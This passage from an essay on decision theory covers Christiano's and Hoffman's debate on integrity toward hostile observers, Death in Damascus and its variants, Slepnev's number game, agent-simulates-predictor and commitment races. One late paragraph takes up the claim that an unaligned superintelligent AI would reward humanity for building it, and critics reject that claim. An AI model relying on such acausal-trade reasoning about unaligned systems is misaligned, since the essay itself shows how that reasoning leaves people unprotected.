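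The numbers support those exceptions. Someone who signs a contract knows what the penalty is and what would trigger it, so the penalty can influence what she does. Punishment can't have deterred someone who never considered how you might react. Keeping a deposit also costs you nothing. A builder who would gain 30 by abandoning your job but forfeit a deposit of 50 expects you to keep the money, whether or not he thinks you are vindictive, because you would be better off keeping it. Every decision theory accepts that reason.

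### When the people judging you are hostile

Christiano's rule asks you to imagine that everyone knows what kind of person you are. Ben Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, objects that this gives hostile people a say in what you do. Suppose you could hide Anne Frank's family in your attic, and your neighbours are Nazis you otherwise get along with. They would be very disappointed to learn what you had done, and the rule seems to count that against hiding the family.

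Hoffman contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's case of a murderer who comes to your door looking for someone you are hiding. Kant held that you may not lie even to the murderer. Hoffman finds that fairly defensible, because in a mostly friendly society it is worth training yourself to be truthful, and an honest person can still slam the door or fight. But the Nazis were the government, not outlaws like the murderer. He argues that in a society like theirs you have much less general interest in being honest, and may want to refuse to cooperate with that society in many ways.

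Christiano replied that you only have to imagine telling your neighbours that if you were a dissident, you would behave subversively. A neighbour who thinks you are a loyal Nazi can believe this without suspecting that anyone is in the attic.

A denial can protect someone in hiding even when the police expect it. Suppose one household in 1,000 is hiding someone, and the police know that every such household would deny it. Households with nothing to hide deny it too, so a denial leaves the police's estimate at 1 in 1,000. If the households hiding someone refused to answer instead, their silence would give them away. Christiano says he would probably lie in a case like this, where refusing to answer would reveal what he wanted to conceal.

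A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) shows the same effect. Alice draws a card that is either High or Low, and may show it to Bob. She wants him to think it is Low. If she always shows him a Low card, he will know that any card she hides is High. An updateless chooser can avoid this by hiding the card whether it is High or Low. One reader of Christiano's post suggested a similar policy for conversation: sometimes refusing to answer harmless questions, so that a refusal reveals little. That is a good way to avoid lying to friends, but it is dangerous if the police arrest people for refusing to answer.

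Hoffman answers that it is dangerous for a regime like the Nazis to believe even the conditional about you. Groups that demand conformity distrust anyone with their own principles, including people who currently agree with them. Suppose the police search 2% of the homes of people who would go along with anything, and 20% of the homes of people who would act on their own judgement. If the police learn that you are the second kind of person, they are ten times as likely to search your home, whether or not you are hiding anyone. If their response is what matters, you should become someone who would go along with anything. Hoffman concludes that this kind of integrity fails as soon as a sufficiently violent gang demands that you abandon your principles.

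Christiano weighs consequences, and the lives in the attic matter far more than the neighbours' good opinion, so the rule doesn't tell you to hand the family over just because your neighbours would approve. The trouble comes from imagining that everybody knows. The police would then find the family, so hiding them would look futile, but you can save them only because the police don't know. To get the right answer, you have to replace the imagined exposure with the actual chance of discovery and treat your neighbours' expectations as a danger to plan around. Hoffman similarly thinks that their disapproval may matter considerably in practice but should carry almost no moral weight.

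It is still unclear whose expectations should count. Christiano's post limits the rule somewhat, because he aims to be someone you will be glad to have dealt with to the extent that he wants to deal with you. Hoffman tentatively draws the line between dealings in which you are trying to reveal information and those in which you are trying to conceal it. This differs from the line between friends and enemies. Armies trying to kill each other still have reason to keep surrender possible, so a soldier can hide her position without ever faking a surrender.

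This reasoning holds only for dealing with people whose trust you have good reason to want, and you need some other moral view to decide who they are. If your friend tells you in secret that she plans to poison her husband, you should warn him, even though she would certainly not have told you had she known you would.

### Death in Damascus

Some predictors can't be appeased. In Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, the predictor's only aim is to be where you are. In the version that Levinstein and Soares use, Death finds you in Damascus and tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death chose a city yesterday by predicting where you would be, he never makes a mistake, and he can't change his plans. If you are in the city he chose tomorrow, you die. You value your life at $1,000.

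CDT has trouble giving any stable advice. Suppose you are 90% confident that you will stay, and so 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Your choice doesn't cause him to be there, so CDT holds that probability fixed:

Stay: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

Flee: 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

Fleeing looks much better. But as you become convinced that you will flee, you also become convinced that Death is in Aleppo, so staying looks better again. The options look equally good only when you think there is a 50.05% chance you will stay. Defenders of CDT disagree about what to do at that point. James Joyce allows you to do either, or to let a coin decide. Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT tells you only what to believe about your choice. If you choose by a mental coin toss with those odds, Death will have predicted the result too, so you die either way, and nearly half the time you also pay a dollar for the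 journey.

FDT recommends staying. If your decision procedure had returned "flee", Death's model of it would have returned "flee" too, and he would be waiting in Aleppo. You can't escape, so you may as well keep the dollar. This assumes that Death runs your procedure or something very like it. If he went by your nationality instead, FDT would recommend whichever city he was less likely to visit, unless the reduction in risk was too small to be worth a dollar. FDT's answer also depends on the unsolved problem of how to evaluate counterpossibles. It depends less on Death being a perfect predictor. If he sometimes made mistakes, fleeing would be worth the dollar only if it raised your chance of survival by more than 0.001.

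In a variant by Arif Ahmed, travel to Aleppo is free, and for $1 you can buy a coin that even Death can't predict. Without it you are certain to die. Using it to choose your city gives you a 50% chance of survival, so buying it is worth $500 − $1 = $499. EDT and FDT recommend the coin. On the versions of CDT that Levinstein and Soares consider, at least one city always looks worth $500 or more, so the coin looks like a waste of a dollar, though they allow that some other version might recommend it. When a predictor wants to hurt you, you benefit from being hard to predict, whereas your friend rewards you for being easy to predict.

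Another variant doesn't depend on how CDT handles instability. You can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. Surviving is worth $1,000 wherever you are.

| | Death is there | Death is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo or Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | $500 | −$1 |

Wherever Death is, both cities would pay you more than Olympus. Standard CDT therefore rules Olympus out, and its followers die in one of the cities with nothing. Followers of EDT and FDT climb and get $500. If Death were sometimes wrong, but equally accurate about every destination, climbing would still be better as long as he was right more than about two thirds of the time. A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that anyone who climbed would have done better by going somewhere else. This is true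 of each climber, but it doesn't help anyone whose choice Death predicts.

A human adversary could make money this way. Suppose a dealer puts $100 in one of two envelopes, choosing the one she expects you to leave, and offers to sell you either for $40. Her predictions are right 90% of the time. You know that one envelope holds the money, so you must think at least one has at least a 50% chance of holding it. If you follow CDT, you value that envelope at $50 or more and buy it. On average you get $10 for your $40. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a bet in 2021 that exploits followers of CDT in a similar way. The simplest defence is to notice that the dealer predicts well and keep your money, as EDT and FDT recommend.

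### Why your partner won't guess 17

Predicting each other can be difficult even for people who want the same thing. In the game where two people win a prize by naming the same number from 1 to 20, picking 17 doesn't make your partner guess 17, because she can't know what drew you to 17 instead of 16. If you picked at random, she has a 1 in 20 chance of matching you whatever she says. An exact copy of you in exactly your situation would also say 17, but without predicting you.

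With an ordinary partner, the best choice depends on which number she is likely to name. If 30% of people name 7 and 2% name 17, then 7 is the better choice under all three theories, unless you have a special reason to think that her reasoning is tied to yours. Christiano says he would base his answer in such cases on updateless decision theory and a reasonable account of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about things that pure reasoning could settle. He adds that the answer sometimes depends on open philosophical questions.

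### When better prediction is a disadvantage

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise, neither gets anything. A human plays against an agent that follows UDT and can simulate her completely. She reasons that the agent will foresee whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any other number would earn it nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent does worse because it is better at prediction.

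The human justifies greed by how the other player will predict it, and this reasoning works even if the predictor isn't very good. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the largest number to 3, so the real choice is between writing 1 and writing 2. Writing 1 gets you $1 for certain, while writing 2 gets you $2 if the other player foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if she writes 2. Greed is therefore better whenever she foresees it more than half the time.

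Readers of that post compare the game to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who plainly can't swerve has the advantage. One reader points out that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent opponent. The rock would win without predicting anyone, because the other driver can see that only she can prevent a crash.

Being able to predict your predictor can hurt you in Newcomb's problem too, in a case called "agent simulates predictor". Suppose the predictor understands how you decide in general but doesn't simulate you, while you have enough computing power to simulate her. Before choosing, you work out what she predicted. You are then certain of her prediction whichever act you consider, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. She knows that you will reason this way, so she leaves the opaque box empty,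 and you get $1,000. If you had been unable to simulate her, you might have taken only the opaque box and got the million.

Transparent boxes caused the same problem for followers of EDT, and updateless choice solved it by having them set aside what they saw. Here you calculated the forecast instead of seeing it, so you would have to set aside a conclusion of your own reasoning, and UDT doesn't explain how to do that.

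Extra computing power doesn't always harm an agent that reasons this way. In a mathematical version of the problem, the agent and the predictor each search for proofs about what will happen. If the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, the agent can prove that taking one box leads to the million, and it takes one box. If the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has more computing power, the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. One commenter notes that the agent in the second case can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes might be the right choice.

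Something similar could happen between friends. Suppose you know your friend so well that on Sunday you are sure she will confide in you on Monday. You can then start planning whom to tell. But if she knows you equally well, she will expect this and not confide in you.

### Racing to commit

One way to avoid these traps is to settle on a policy before you work out what the other side will do, but the other side can do the same. Suppose each player in Slepnev's game can either commit to writing 9 without looking, or look first and respond. If both look first, they agree on 5 each.

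| | She commits to 9 | She looks first |
|---|---|---|
| You commit to 9 | $0 | $9 |
| You look first | $1 | $5 |

If *c* is the chance that she commits, you average 9(1 − c) dollars by committing and c + 5(1 − c) by looking first. Committing is better whenever *c* is below 0.8, so in a population where everyone reasons this way, the share of people who commit should rise to about 80%. Each player then averages $1.80, compared with $5 if everyone looked first, and in 64% of pairs both players commit and get nothing. This is called a commitment race because each side gains by committing before it has thought about the other.

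Extortion can turn into the same race. A company might refuse every ransom demand in the hope that gangs will notice and leave it alone, while a gang attacks even companies it predicts will refuse, hoping that companies will notice and give in. If both stick to their policies, the company loses its files and the gang gets no ransom.

The race also rewards people for committing when they know least. *Embedded Agency* argues that UDT makes sense only if your earlier self can foresee every possible situation, whereas a real agent must be able to think of new possibilities. If someone commits to 9 before realizing that her opponent might do the same, she has made a poor decision, and she can't correct it if the commitment is binding. If she leaves room to reconsider, a determined opponent can take advantage of that.

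One proposed solution is to look first for a fair joint plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who writes 9 and who writes 1, which averages $5 each. If you find that the other player has already committed to 9, you write 1 only some of the time. As long as you do so less than five ninths of the time, she averages less than $5 and would have done better to accept the plan. Writing 1 half the time costs you an average of 50 cents compared with always writing it.

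That sacrifice, like refusing a ransom, benefits you only if she foresees it before she commits. She may also have a different idea of what is fair and punish you for yours. Whether the plan works depends on what you each believed about the other before either of you started reasoning, and someone who starts with wrong beliefs may commit to something terrible.

### Being predictable to someone you can't read

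FDT recommends cooperating with a copy, but cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires each player's act to depend on the other's. The twins that Yudkowsky and Soares describe meet this condition because each knows that the other reasons as she does. Soares calls it a common confusion to think that FDT's followers are nice to everyone.

Suppose you play for the same stakes against a stranger who can read you perfectly, but you can't read her at all. She sees that you will cooperate, so she gets $1,000,000 if she cooperates too and $1,001,000 if she defects. You would have cooperated whatever she was like, so she defects and you get nothing.

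To give her a reason to cooperate, you have to be able to tell something about her and act on it. Suppose you cooperate with probability *h* if she is going to cooperate, and with probability *f* if she is going to defect. She averages h × $1,000,000 by cooperating and f × $1,000,000 + $1,000 by defecting, so cooperating is better for her when

h − f > 0.001.

At these stakes you need only a slight ability to predict her, and she has to know that you have it. If you have none, *h* equals *f*, and she gains $1,000 by defecting, no matter how well she can predict you.

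Some people have understood FDT and similar theories to imply that if humanity "cooperates" by building a superintelligent AI that doesn't share its values, the AI will treat people well in return. Critics answer that nobody can currently make the decision to build an AI depend on how it would behave afterwards, and if people would build it either way, it has nothing to reciprocate. They accept that trade might be possible if people could reliably predict which AIs would reward them and build only those, but making such predictions could be harder than giving an AI human values.

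You benefit from being predictable to your friend, even though she can read you better than you can read her, because she wants to confide in someone who will keep quiet. The driver in the desert likewise wants a passenger who will pay the $1,000. Neither of them would gain by treating a trustworthy person badly, but the stranger in the prisoner's dilemma would. The surer she is that you will cooperate, the surer she can be of getting the extra $1,000 by defecting.
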